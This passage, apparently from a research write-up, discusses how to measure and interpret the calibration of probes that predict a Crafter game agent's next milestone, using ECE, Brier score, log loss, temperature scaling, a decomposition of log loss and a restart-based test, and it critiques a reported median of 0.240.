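If $\hat{y}$ is the probe's first choice and $\hat{p}$ its top probability, the probe is calibrated when

$$P(y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that occurs. Among the states where the top probability is 0.7, the first choice should be right 70% of the time. A stricter definition requires this of every milestone's probability, so that iron follows in 5% of the states where the probe gives iron 0.05.

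To check the definition on real data, researchers sort test states into bins by top probability and compare the mean top probability in each bin with the accuracy there. A plot of accuracy against top probability is a *reliability diagram*, and a calibrated probe's points lie on the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the distances from the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

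Here $n_b$ is the number of states in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ their mean top probability. An invented probe with 1,000 test states might give these results:

| Top probability | States | Mean top probability | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 200 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
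| above 0.8 | 200 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

The ECE is $0.2 \times 0.08 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.17 = 0.08$. The probe is underconfident when its top probability is low and overconfident when it is high.

A simpler check is to compare the probe's mean top probability over all states with its overall accuracy. For a calibrated probe, averaging the definition over all states makes these equal, so a difference proves miscalibration. In the example they are 0.608 and 0.56. The difference of 0.048 is smaller than the ECE because the underconfident bin partly offsets the overconfident ones. A miscalibrated probe can pass this check if its overconfidence and underconfidence offset each other completely.

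The ECE has weaknesses of its own. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if it always predicts the base rate. In Crafter, a probe that ignored the activations and always gave each milestone a probability equal to its share of the labels would have an ECE of zero. The usual ECE also ignores every probability except the top one, and its value depends on the choice of bins. With few states per bin, it tends to be too high because chance differences between accuracy and top probability add up instead of cancelling.

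### Brier score and log loss

Two other measures use the probabilities directly and need no bins. The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, and the *log loss* is the cross-entropy that the probe minimises in training, measured on test states:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j}\left(p_{ij} - \mathbb{1}[y_i = j]\right)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{i y_i}$$

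The term $\mathbb{1}[y_i = j]$ is 1 for the milestone that came next and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both scores. The Brier score runs from 0 to 2 in this form, but for yes-or-no predictions researchers usually count only one of the two classes, so it runs from 0 to 1. The log loss has no upper limit. If the probe gave a probability of one in a million to the milestone that came next, that prediction alone adds 13.8 to the sum, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the score.

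Both are *proper* scores, which means that a probe gets the best expected score by outputting the true probabilities. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) separates each score into calibration error and *refinement error*, the part that remains after the best possible recalibration. A poor score alone therefore doesn't reveal whether the probe's predictions contain little information about the reward or are badly calibrated.

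The log loss needs only the true-label probabilities that Moon and colleagues plotted, so they could have reported it without further measurement. It would have been a better summary than the median, which isn't a proper score.

### A calibrated probe with a low median

A hypothetical game has two equally common kinds of state. In the first, wood comes next with probability 0.9 and a drink with probability 0.1. In the second, a cow, a sapling and a zombie each come next with probability one third.

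A probe that knows these odds exactly is right 90% of the time in the first kind of state and a third of the time in the second, so its accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.617$$

Its mean top probability is also 0.617, and its calibration error is zero. It assigns the true label a probability of 0.1 in 5% of all states, 0.333 in 50% and 0.9 in 45%, so the median is 0.333. This probe looks unconfident by Moon and colleagues' measure, even though no probe could do better.

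We can compare this probe with two worse ones. The first always gives 0.98 to its top choice and splits the remaining 0.02 equally among the other possible milestones. The second predicts the overall base rates in every state: 0.45 for wood, 0.05 for a drink and 0.167 for each of the other three.

| Probe | Accuracy | Median true-label probability | Calibration error | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
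| Knows the odds | 61.7% | 0.333 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Always 0.98 | 61.7% | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Base rates only | 45.0% | 0.167 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.40 |

Overstating every prediction raises the median from 0.333 to 0.98 without adding any information. The Brier score and log loss penalise this so heavily that the overstating probe ranks below the base-rate probe, even though the overstating probe, unlike the base-rate probe, distinguishes the two kinds of state. Calibration error doesn't measure this ability, so the base-rate probe scores as well on it as the probe that gives the correct odds.

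### What 0.240 does and doesn't show

In Crafter, the median probability that the probe assigns to the true milestone depends on the probe's accuracy as well as its confidence. The probabilities sum to 1, so any milestone with a probability above 0.5 must be the probe's first choice. The true milestone can therefore have a probability above 0.5 only in states that the probe gets right. The PPO probe was right in 44.9% of states, so its median could not have been above 0.5, however confident it was.

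Below that ceiling, a median of 0.240 is compatible with any kind of calibration. Here are three invented probes, each with 44.9% accuracy:

- One gives its first choice 0.25 in every state, and gives the true milestone 0.24 whenever the first choice is wrong. It is badly underconfident.
- One gives its first choice 0.70 in every state, and again gives the true milestone 0.24 when it is wrong. It is badly overconfident.
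- One gives four milestones 0.449, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.071 in every state, and the outcomes follow exactly those odds. It is perfectly calibrated.

All three have a median true-label probability of 0.24, but their mean top probabilities are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.449, so reporting the mean top probability would have distinguished them. Moon and colleagues report neither that mean nor an ECE or reliability diagram. Their median of 0.240 is therefore not a calibration result and doesn't show that the probe was underconfident.

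The comparison with the distilled encoder has a related problem. That encoder's probe was 73.6% accurate, so the ceiling of 0.5 didn't apply to its median true-label probability. The median can jump when accuracy passes 50%. If a probe always gave 0.9 to its first choice, its median would be at most 0.1 at 49% accuracy and 0.9 at 51%. This threshold probably explains some of the increase from 0.240 to 0.752. The rise in accuracy is evidence that the next milestone became easier to predict, but the rise in the median adds much less evidence than its size suggests.

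### How training changes the probabilities

A probe's probabilities also depend on how the researcher trains it, even when the activations and labels stay the same.

**Training length.** Multiplying all of a linear probe's weights and offsets by one positive number changes its probabilities but not its first choice. Doubling the raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87, and halving them lowers it to 0.51. A probe usually starts with small weights, so it is underconfident early in training. If the weights come to separate the training states perfectly, scaling them up always reduces the training loss.

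*Rethinking Early Stopping* describes the same pattern in deep networks. Once a network separates its training set well, it has to make very confident predictions to stay calibrated on that set, and these are too confident for new data. Calibration error and refinement error therefore reach their minimums at different times during training. The paper proposes choosing the stopping point by refinement error and fixing calibration afterwards.

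Moon and colleagues trained each probe for 500 epochs and don't mention a stopping rule. A probe with 22,550 parameters, trained on many near-duplicate states, may well be overconfident on new episodes. The degree of overconfidence may also differ between the two encoders. If one encoder's activations are larger, the same change in the probe's weights produces more extreme scores, so training for the same number of epochs doesn't guarantee equally confident probes. Nobody has checked how much this contributed to the difference in medians.

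A regularisation penalty on the squared size of a probe's weights keeps them small. This protects the probe from overfitting, but too strong a penalty makes it underconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that regularisation and model capacity strongly affect calibration, and that a network's probabilities can get worse while its classifications improve. Moon and colleagues do not mention a penalty.

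**Class weighting.** Researchers often give rare classes more weight in the training loss so that the probe doesn't ignore them. This can raise macro F1, but it distorts the probabilities. If class $j$ has weight $w_j$ and true probability $q_j$ in some state, the probability that minimises the weighted loss there is

$$p_j = \frac{w_j q_j}{\sum_i w_i q_i}$$

Suppose stone comes next with probability 0.95 and iron with probability 0.05. If iron has ten times the weight of stone in the training loss, the best prediction for iron becomes $0.5 / 1.45 = 0.34$. Dividing the predictions by the weights and rescaling them to sum to 1 recovers the 0.05. This correction is only approximate for a linear probe that can't reach the optimum in every state.

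*Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites medical prediction simulations by Van den Goorbergh and colleagues in which logistic regression strongly overestimated the probability of the rare class after they duplicated rare cases or removed common ones. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) develops a method for recovering the probabilities after class weighting and tests it on pneumonia detection.

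Limiting the number of states from any one wait, as the dataset recipe above recommends, has a similar effect because it changes how common each label is. The probe's probabilities then apply to the reduced dataset, so a researcher who wants probabilities for ordinary play has to recalibrate and test the probe on states sampled from complete episodes.

### Temperature scaling

The standard correction for overconfidence or underconfidence is *temperature scaling*, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* popularised. It divides all the raw scores $z$ by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

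$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z / T)$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the milestones stays the same, so accuracy and macro F1 can't change. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that deep classifiers typically need a temperature above 1 because they are commonly overconfident.

For a next-milestone probe, the procedure would be:

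1. Train the probe on the training episodes and freeze it.
2. Run it on separate calibration episodes and choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss.
3. Apply this $T$ to the test episodes and measure calibration there.

The calibration episodes have to be separate from the training episodes because the probe is usually more accurate on episodes it was trained on. A temperature fitted on those would be too low, leaving the probe overconfident on new episodes. Moon and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, so a repeat of their test would need a third set for calibration.

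*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) chooses $T$ by minimising log loss, so the choice doesn't depend on how predictions are binned. Some researchers minimise the ECE instead.

A single temperature can't correct every kind of error. In the game with two kinds of state, the best temperature for the overstating probe is about 5.6, with the impossible milestones left at zero. This lowers its log loss from 1.74 to 0.83, most of the way to the best possible 0.71. But the scaled probe is now underconfident in one half of the game, where it gives wood 0.67 when the true probability is 0.9. It is still overconfident in the other half, where it gives its first choice 0.53 when the true probability is 0.33.

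More flexible corrections exist. *Vector scaling* gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so it can undo some of the distortion from class weighting, but it needs more calibration data. For yes-or-no probes, such as one that predicts a drink within five steps, *Platt scaling* fits a multiplier and an offset:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

*Isotonic regression* can fit any non-decreasing curve from the old probabilities to the new ones. All these methods use only the probe's scores, so they can't distinguish two states with the same scores.

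### Errors that cancel across kinds of state

The scaled probe above also shows how a reliability diagram can hide calibration errors. Its top probabilities for the two kinds of state are 0.67, which is 0.23 too low, and 0.53, which is 0.20 too high. If one wide bin contained both kinds, the mean top probability would be 0.60 and the accuracy 0.62, so the calibration error would seem to be only 0.02.

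Narrower bins would solve the problem in this case, but not when the probe gives the same probability in both kinds of state. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built such a case with 10,000 artificial data points in three clusters. The predictions were correct in one cluster, too high in another and too low in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked almost perfect, even though a prediction of 50% came true about 73% of the time in the cluster where predictions were too low and 27% of the time where they were too high.

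They then trained a network to find such regions without using the cluster labels. It groups inputs so that the average of outcome minus predicted probability in each region is as far from zero as possible, with a penalty for regions that are too small. Its error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. They also applied the method to twelve language models on four benchmarks and found hidden differences in calibration in many cases, though some models were wrong in the same direction in almost every region.

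A Crafter researcher can start simply, by drawing separate reliability diagrams for states grouped by inventory, step number or time left until the milestone. If each group contains enough episodes, the diagrams could show, for example, that a probe is overconfident about coal when the agent has a wood pickaxe and underconfident about drinks early in the episode.

### Recent measurements on language-model probes

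In 2026, several groups measured the calibration of probes on language models that predict whether an answer or statement is correct. Calibrating a probe is easier for this yes-or-no question than for a choice among 22 milestones.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used linear probes to separate correct from incorrect medical statements in 16 combinations of language model and writing style. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) probed the middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, at the end of its answers. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2027) probed five open models on factual, logical and mathematical questions. Kale's figures below are averages over the three subjects, for probes that read the activations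 after the model had answered.

| Task and probe | ECE before recalibration | ECE after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Medical statements, linear | 0.341 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3.5-9B answers, linear | 0.141 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3.5-9B answers, two hidden layers | 0.125 | 0.039 |
| Three subjects, logistic regression | 0.160 | – |
| Three subjects, one hidden layer | 0.421 | – |
| Three subjects, two hidden layers | 0.424 | – |

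Recalibration helped in every case the researchers tried, but didn't always help enough. On the medical statements, 15 of the 16 combinations still had an error above 0.05, a conventional limit for good calibration. Isotonic regression reduced the average error only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small calibration set. The medical probes were good at ranking correct statements above incorrect ones, even though their probabilities were unreliable. For one model, the best cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect" ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

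The results conflict on whether hidden layers harm calibration. Shi and colleagues' probe with hidden layers had a slightly lower ECE than their linear one, but in Kale's comparison, hidden layers more than doubled the ECE. The amount of training data may explain much of the disagreement. Kale compared the designs with only 600 training examples and attributes the higher ECE to overfitting. An ECE of 0.42 is what a probe would get if it were almost certain every time and wrong 42% of the time, which fits that explanation. More data also helped Kale's linear probes, whose average ECE across the five models fell from 0.245 with 25 training examples to 0.167 with 500. Kale didn't report whether recalibration would have fixed the larger probes, so the result is more a warning about small datasets than a general argument for linear probes.

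The ranking of probes can also depend on the measure. After Platt scaling, Shi and colleagues' probe with hidden layers had the lower ECE, but the linear probe had the better Brier score, 0.184 against 0.196. (A constant prediction of 50% would score 0.25.) The linear probe was less well calibrated by ECE, but it separated correct from incorrect answers well enough to get the better Brier score.

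Kale chose which layer to probe by the lowest ECE on validation data, which is risky for the same reason. On factual questions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the layer 8 probe had a slightly lower ECE than the layer 16 probe (0.08 versus 0.09), but it was less informative, with an AUROC of 0.69 versus 0.79. Log loss would be a safer criterion.

Shi and colleagues also found evidence of errors cancelling across datasets. They trained a confidence estimator by adapting the language model itself. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.093 for all seven datasets together but averaged 0.171 within each dataset. Some of that gap is an artefact of small samples. With 536 questions, seven datasets and 15 bins, each bin would contain about five questions if spread evenly, and even a perfectly calibrated estimator would then show an error of around 0.15. However, chance is a less convincing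 explanation for the similar gap they found with other confidence signals, where ECE was 0.04–0.09 overall and 0.14–0.18 within datasets, because those tests used 1,936 questions per model.

### What a report should contain

A study of a next-milestone probe should report enough for readers to separate what the probe knows from how it states it:

- Accuracy and macro F1, together with the mean top probability.
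- Log loss and Brier score, with the same scores for a probe that gives only base rates and for one trained on the raw observations.
- A reliability diagram with the number of states in each bin, and the ECE with its binning rule. It helps to add the ECE that a perfectly calibrated probe would get by chance on the same number of episodes.
- The same calibration measures for separate groups of states, such as those with and without a pickaxe.
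- Results before and after temperature scaling, the fitted temperature, and the number of calibration episodes.
- The number of epochs, the stopping rule, the strength of any penalty on the weights, and any class weights.
- The full distribution of true-label probabilities, under that name, if the study compares its results with the Crafter figures.
- Error bars from resampling whole episodes.

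## Why a probe's predictions may be unconfident

A probe can be perfectly calibrated and still give every milestone a modest probability. This can happen because the next milestone isn't determined yet, because the activations lack the information that determines it, or because the probe fails to extract that information. The probe's average log loss is the sum of three parts, one for each of these causes, and researchers who can restart the game can estimate or at least bound each part.

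### Three parts of the log loss

Let $Y$ be the next milestone, $S$ the full state of the game, and $Z$ the latent representation. The state includes the whole map, the creatures, the inventory, the milestones reached so far and the current image, but not the random numbers the game and the player have yet to draw. The probe gives milestone $y$ the probability $q(y \mid Z)$.

For one particular value $z$ of the representation, the probe's expected loss in bits is

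$$-\sum_y P(y \mid z)\log_2 q(y \mid z) = H(Y \mid Z=z) + \sum_y P(y \mid z)\log_2\frac{P(y \mid z)}{q(y \mid z)}$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is zero if they agree and positive otherwise. Averaging over all values of $z$ gives $L = H(Y \mid Z) + M$, where the *misfit* $M$ is the average divergence. The misfit is the same quantity as the probe error in the earlier cross-entropy formula.

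The network computes $Z$ from $S$, so $Z$ adds nothing for a predictor that already has $S$, and $H(Y \mid S, Z) = H(Y \mid S)$. It follows that $I(Y;S \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid S)$. Substituting for $H(Y \mid Z)$ gives the decomposition:

$$L = H(Y \mid S) + I(Y;S \mid Z) + M$$

- $H(Y \mid S)$ is the irreducible uncertainty. It would remain for a predictor with the complete game state, the player's policy and unlimited computing power.
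- $I(Y;S \mid Z)$ is the information that the representation lacks. It measures how much the full state would help a predictor that already had $Z$.
- $M$ is the probe's own error in turning $Z$ into probabilities.

The earlier game with two kinds of state has an irreducible uncertainty of 1.03 bits. The base-rate probe has a loss of 2.03 bits. If its encoder gave the same output for every state, the extra bit would be entirely missing information. The probe that always assigns a probability of 0.98 to its first choice has a loss of 2.51 bits. Its extra 1.49 bits are entirely misfit, because it distinguishes the two kinds of state.

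That second probe also shows that a high loss doesn't imply low confidence. Misfit can make a probe either overconfident or underconfident. In a fully calibrated probe, however, the average entropy of the predictions equals the average log loss, so irreducible uncertainty and missing information raise both by the same amount, making the probe less confident.

Recalibration removes only part of the misfit. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive decompositions of this kind for every proper score, starting from the predicted probabilities instead of the activations. If $Q$ is the probe's list of probabilities for a state, their result splits the misfit as follows:

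$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y \mid Q)\,\|\,Q\big)\right] + I(Y;Z \mid Q)$$

The first part is miscalibration, which perfect recalibration would remove. The second comes from information that the activations contain but the probe's probabilities don't. In one example, a classifier always predicts 50%, although the true probability is 90% in half the cases and 10% in the other half. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is 0.53 bits per case higher than if it predicted the true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls this *grouping loss*. The hidden errors that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar looked for also cause grouping loss, since they cancel out among cases with the same predicted probability.

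A small worked example in *Classifier Calibration* (2021) has a log loss of 1.12. Recalibration could remove 0.29 of this, another 0.19 is grouping loss, and the remaining 0.64 is irreducible.

### The agent's view and the source of the labels

The information that the representation lacks may never have reached the encoder. Crafter's image $O$ shows only a small part of the world. Splitting the middle term at the image gives

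$$I(Y;S \mid Z) = I(Y;S \mid O) + I(Y;O \mid Z)$$

The first part is the uncertainty caused by the agent's limited view, which no memoryless encoder could reduce. The second is the uncertainty caused by information in the image that the encoder loses. For an agent with memory, $O$ stands for the whole history of observations and actions. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use a similar four-part decomposition, with a hidden state of the world, to show that "irreducible" is always relative to what the predictor can observe. For a predictor that has only the image, the uncertainty from the limited view is also irreducible.

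Labels from another player's episodes complicate this further. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on an expert's milestones and tests it on the agent's own. Even a perfect fit to the expert then has a misfit of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{agent}}(Y \mid Z)\,\|\,P_{\text{expert}}(Y \mid Z)\big)\right]$$

If the expert prefers coal to a cow 90% of the time and the agent does so 10% of the time, the penalty is 2.5 bits.

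Moon and colleagues used the expert's labels for both training and testing, so their loss doesn't include this term, and all of it concerns the expert's future. Suppose iron is in view half the time. The expert collects iron whenever it is in view and drinks otherwise, while the PPO agent always drinks. An encoder that can't distinguish iron from plain stone would then be missing 1 bit of information about the expert's next milestone, but none about the agent's own.

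### Concrete causes

A PPO agent draws its actions at random, and Moon and colleagues' training included a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out. But random actions don't always make the next milestone uncertain. An agent with a tree to its north-west can choose randomly between north and west at every step and still be certain to collect wood next. For an agent between a cow and a lake, one random step may determine which milestone comes next.

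Several equally close milestones add irreducible uncertainty only if which one the agent reaches first is random. In that case, two equally likely milestones add 1 bit of uncertainty and three add 1.58 bits. If the agent always continues in the direction it is facing, the state determines which one it reaches first, so any uncertainty in the probe's predictions has another source.

Random creatures and random terrain affect different terms. As Hafner describes, Crafter moves its creatures at random and adds and removes cows and zombies during the episode, so a saved state doesn't determine whether a zombie will appear. The terrain is also random, but the game generates it once, at the start. A lake just outside the image is therefore already part of $S$, so it falls under the term for the limited view. That term also covers past milestones that left no trace in the inventory and anything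 that noise hides in the night-time image.

The further away a milestone is, the more likely another one is to come first. If there is a 3% chance at each step of reaching another new milestone, the original one still comes next with probability 0.74 from 10 steps away, 0.40 from 30 steps and 0.05 from 100 steps. A distant milestone is also more likely to be off-screen, so distance can increase both the irreducible uncertainty and the uncertainty caused by the limited view.

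The remaining causes lie in the probe. A linear probe can't use information that the network stores nonlinearly, as in the earlier example where the agent's direction and the lake's position were useful only when multiplied together. Too little training, an overly strong penalty on the weights or very small activations can also make a probe's probabilities too even.

Researchers can rule out much of this in advance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* standardises the activations before fitting a penalised probe, which prevents the scaling problem. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) chooses the strength of the penalty by cross-validation inside the training data, keeping all runs of a task in the same fold. It also tests the whole procedure on random noise, on shuffled labels and on a feature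 that encodes the outcome. A researcher using Crafter could run the last test by appending the true next milestone to the activations. If the probe's predictions were still unconfident, its training would be at fault.

### Restarting the game

Ordinary episodes give only one outcome per state, which isn't enough to separate irreducible uncertainty from missing information. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why with an example about X-rays. A model gives many scans a 50% probability that the bone needs a cast. These scans may all be ambiguous, or half the bones may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, and the model can't tell them apart. If one doctor labels each scan, the labels split 50–50 in both cases, but if two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans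 and none of the clear ones.

A game simulator can supply as many independent outcomes as the researcher wants:

1. Save the complete game state at, say, 2,000 moments in the test episodes, along with any memory the player has. The expert in the Crafter study has such a memory, because its policy receives a vector for the last milestone.
2. Restart each state 100 times. Let the player whose milestones the probe predicts continue until the next new milestone, death or the time limit. Use fresh random numbers each time. Crafter derives all its randomness from a seed, so a restart that also restores the random-number generator would replay the same random draws.
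3. Count how often each milestone follows. The entropy of these frequencies, averaged over the states, estimates $H(Y \mid S)$.
4. Compare the frequencies with the probe's probabilities in the same states. The average KL divergence between them estimates $I(Y;S \mid Z) + M$.
5. Recalibrate the probe on separate episodes. The fall in its log loss estimates the miscalibration.
6. Train a stronger probe on the same activations, recalibrate it and measure how much further the loss falls. A linear probe is a special case of a two-layer one, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) notes, so the best two-layer probe can't be worse. An actual two-layer probe can be, if it overfits.
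7. Train a large convolutional network on the images. Its loss is an upper limit on $H(Y \mid O)$. Subtracting the irreducible uncertainty gives an upper limit on the cost of the limited view.

With 100 restarts, a frequency near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025), a reposted paper from the 1990s, reports that choosing a backgammon move takes 10,000 or more trials for each candidate, because the candidates often differ in expected value by only about 0.01. The milestone test needs fewer because most of the error averages out over 2,000 states.

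Small samples tend to make outcomes look more predictable than they are, so the entropy estimate is too low, and this error doesn't average out. With four plausible milestones, the bias is about 0.02 bits for 100 restarts and 0.11 bits for 20. The Brier score needs fewer restarts, since Ahdritz and colleagues show that two outcomes per case are enough. Its irreducible part is the share of pairs in which the two restarts lead to different milestones.

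If the average wait is 50 steps, the whole procedure takes 10 million steps, ten times the number Moon and colleagues used to train the agent. That is practical in Craftax-Classic, which runs about 250 times faster than Crafter according to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*.

Measuring exactly how much the limited view worsens predictions would be much harder, because the researcher would have to restart the game from many different worlds that all match what the agent has observed. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) discusses ways of sampling such hidden states. The simplest is to generate states at random and discard those that don't match, but hardly any random Crafter world would match an image cell for cell. The upper limit from the convolutional network is more practical.

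### Has anyone done this?

No published study appears to have compared a probe's probabilities with restart frequencies in a game agent. Chung and colleagues came close when they ran their Sokoban agents in a learned world model. They note that a perfect model would give the exact distribution of future events, but set that case aside as impractical in most settings.

In the experiment, two of the three terms are zero for the IMPALA agent. Sokoban has no randomness, the whole board is visible, and the agents always took their most probable action. The IMPALA agent also had no memory, so the board determined everything that followed. The predictor always received the board, so all of its errors were due to misfit.

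*What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) estimates how many points each possible action earns by restoring saved game states and letting a frozen player continue from them several times. It doesn't compare these estimates with a probe's predictions.

The nearest equivalent is in work on language models. *VinePPO* (2024) samples 256 continuations from each step of a model's reasoning and compares their average result with the estimate from PPO's value network. The network's estimates were poor at first, and even late in training only about 65% were within 0.05 of the sampled average. *TPPO* (2026) uses continuations in the same way, at fixed points along a response. Both papers check a single value estimate, whereas a milestone probe outputs 22 probabilities.

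Restarts can also show that chance plays almost no role in the outcome. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) took recorded states of an agent that repairs computer networks and resumed the agent four times from each. Of 102 states just before an action, 85 led to failure every time, 16 led to success every time, and one gave mixed results. Four restarts are weak evidence about a single state, because an agent with an 80% chance of success would succeed in all four 41% of the time. But if all 102 states had odds like that, about 59% would have given mixed results. Irreducible uncertainty therefore couldn't explain unconfident predictions from a probe of this agent.

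Training a milestone probe on restart frequencies would also give it less noisy labels than training it on single outcomes. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) similarly does the repeated sampling once, then trains a forecaster on the resulting statistics.

### An example in bits

Suppose a researcher runs the procedure and gets these results:

| Predictor | Log loss (bits) | Improvement |
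|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2.1 | – |
| Linear probe, recalibrated | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Nonlinear probe, recalibrated | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Restart frequencies | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The linear probe's probabilities were miscalibrated, which added 0.2 bits to its loss. Another 0.3 bits of loss came from information that was in the activations but that the linear probe couldn't extract. No encoder or probe could remove the remaining 1.0 bit.

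The nonlinear probe shows that $H(Y \mid Z)$ is at most 1.6 bits, so at most 0.6 bits are missing from the representation. If a stronger probe reached 1.3 bits, at most 0.3 bits would be missing.

Now suppose a convolutional network trained on the images reaches 1.4 bits. The limited view then adds at most 0.4 bits. The 0.2-bit difference between this network and the nonlinear probe suggests that the encoder lost some information visible in the images, but the probe might just need more training data.

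A loss of $L$ bits corresponds to a true-label probability of $2^{-L}$, as a geometric mean over states. This is 0.23 for the original linear probe and only 0.50 for the restart frequencies, which no predictor can beat. (Moon and colleagues' 0.240 is a median, so it can't be converted to bits in this way.)

### How confidence should change with distance

The causes also differ in how confidence changes as the milestone gets closer. But grouping states by the number of steps left before the milestone in the recorded episode uses hindsight. Suppose an agent is equally likely to collect wood in 2 steps or eat a cow in 30. A perfect probe gives wood a probability of 0.5. Among the states that turned out to be 2 steps from a milestone, though, the milestone was always wood, so the perfect probe looks underconfident. Reliability diagrams for separate waiting times have the same problem.

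Restarts avoid it. The researcher can group states by their median wait across restarts, and then compare the probe's probabilities with the restart frequencies in each group:

| Main cause | Far from the milestone | Close to it | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Probe and restarts are both uncertain | Both usually become confident | Nothing |
| Limited view | Probe is less certain than restarts | Gap shrinks once the target is in view | Memory or a wider view |
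| Details lost by the encoder | Gap wherever those details matter | Gap remains with the target in view | A different encoder |
| Nonlinear storage | Gap for the linear probe | Gap can remain | A stronger probe |
| Too little training or poor scaling | Probabilities are too even | Still too even one step before | Retraining or recalibration |
| Labels from another player | Probe matches that player's restarts, not the agent's | Gap shrinks if both would take the same milestone | Labels from the agent's own play |

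Chance can keep the next reward uncertain until the last step. An agent standing at a table with enough wood can make either a pickaxe or a sword in its next step. If it chooses at random, 1 bit of uncertainty remains until it reaches the milestone.

In Crafter, Alabdulkarim and colleagues found that the outputs of their predictors for groups of achievements rose until the agent reached the achievement, then dropped immediately. The predictors' targets are discounted, which could produce this rise without any growth in confidence. With a discount factor of 0.95, the target for a milestone that is certain throughout would still rise from 0.60 ten steps away to 1 on arrival. A next-milestone probe has no discount, so any rise in its probabilities would need another cause.

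### What the Crafter result leaves open

Moon and colleagues tested both encoders on the same images and labels. Irreducible uncertainty and the limited view were therefore the same for both, so they can't explain why the PPO encoder's probe did worse than the distilled encoder's.

They probably aren't the main reason for its low probabilities either. A perfect predictor with access to the image would be at least as accurate as the distilled encoder's probe, which reached 73.6%. Since a perfect predictor is calibrated, its mean top probability would also be at least 0.736, and it would give the true milestone at least 0.54 on average. This can be tested by having the expert resume play many times from each of these states. The most common next milestone should follow in at least 73.6% of restarts on average. If states from the same episodes were in both the training and the test data, though,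 73.6% is too high and these limits are weaker.

Three explanations for the PPO result remain: the encoder may have lost visible details, it may have kept them in a form that a linear probe can't use, or the probe may have fitted the activations badly. Achievement distillation groups states by their next milestone, so it could have raised the probe's accuracy just by rearranging information that the PPO encoder also had. Training the probe for 500 epochs makes serious undertraining unlikely, but *Supplementary Material for Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* doesn't mention standardising the activations or recalibrating the probe.

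The expert's labels can't show whether the PPO encoder contains more information about its own agent's next milestone than about the expert's. Testing that requires new episodes. A nonlinear probe of the PPO activations requires only the existing data, so it is the easiest next test. If its accuracy on unseen episodes came close to that of the distilled encoder's probe, the PPO encoder would already have contained most of the information, and Moon and colleagues' conclusion that its representation is only weakly related to the next milestone would be wrong.

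## From prediction to planning: what further tests show

Because the probe gave low probabilities to their PPO agent's next milestones, Moon and colleagues suggested that the agent may struggle to act towards a goal. This assumes that the next milestone is easy to predict from an agent's activations if the agent plans and hard to predict if it doesn't, but both parts of this assumption can be false.

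To tell whether an agent plans or only reacts, researchers need tests that go beyond a probe's accuracy or confidence. An agent that always walks to the nearest object it can use never compares courses of action, but its next milestone is almost certain, and a probe can predict it well if the activations contain which object is nearest. Another agent might predict what would happen if it went to the cow or to the lake, find both equally good and pick one at random. This agent plans, but nobody can do better than giving each milestone a 50% chance.

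### Three conditions for planning

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it meets three conditions:

1. It forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence the actions it takes.

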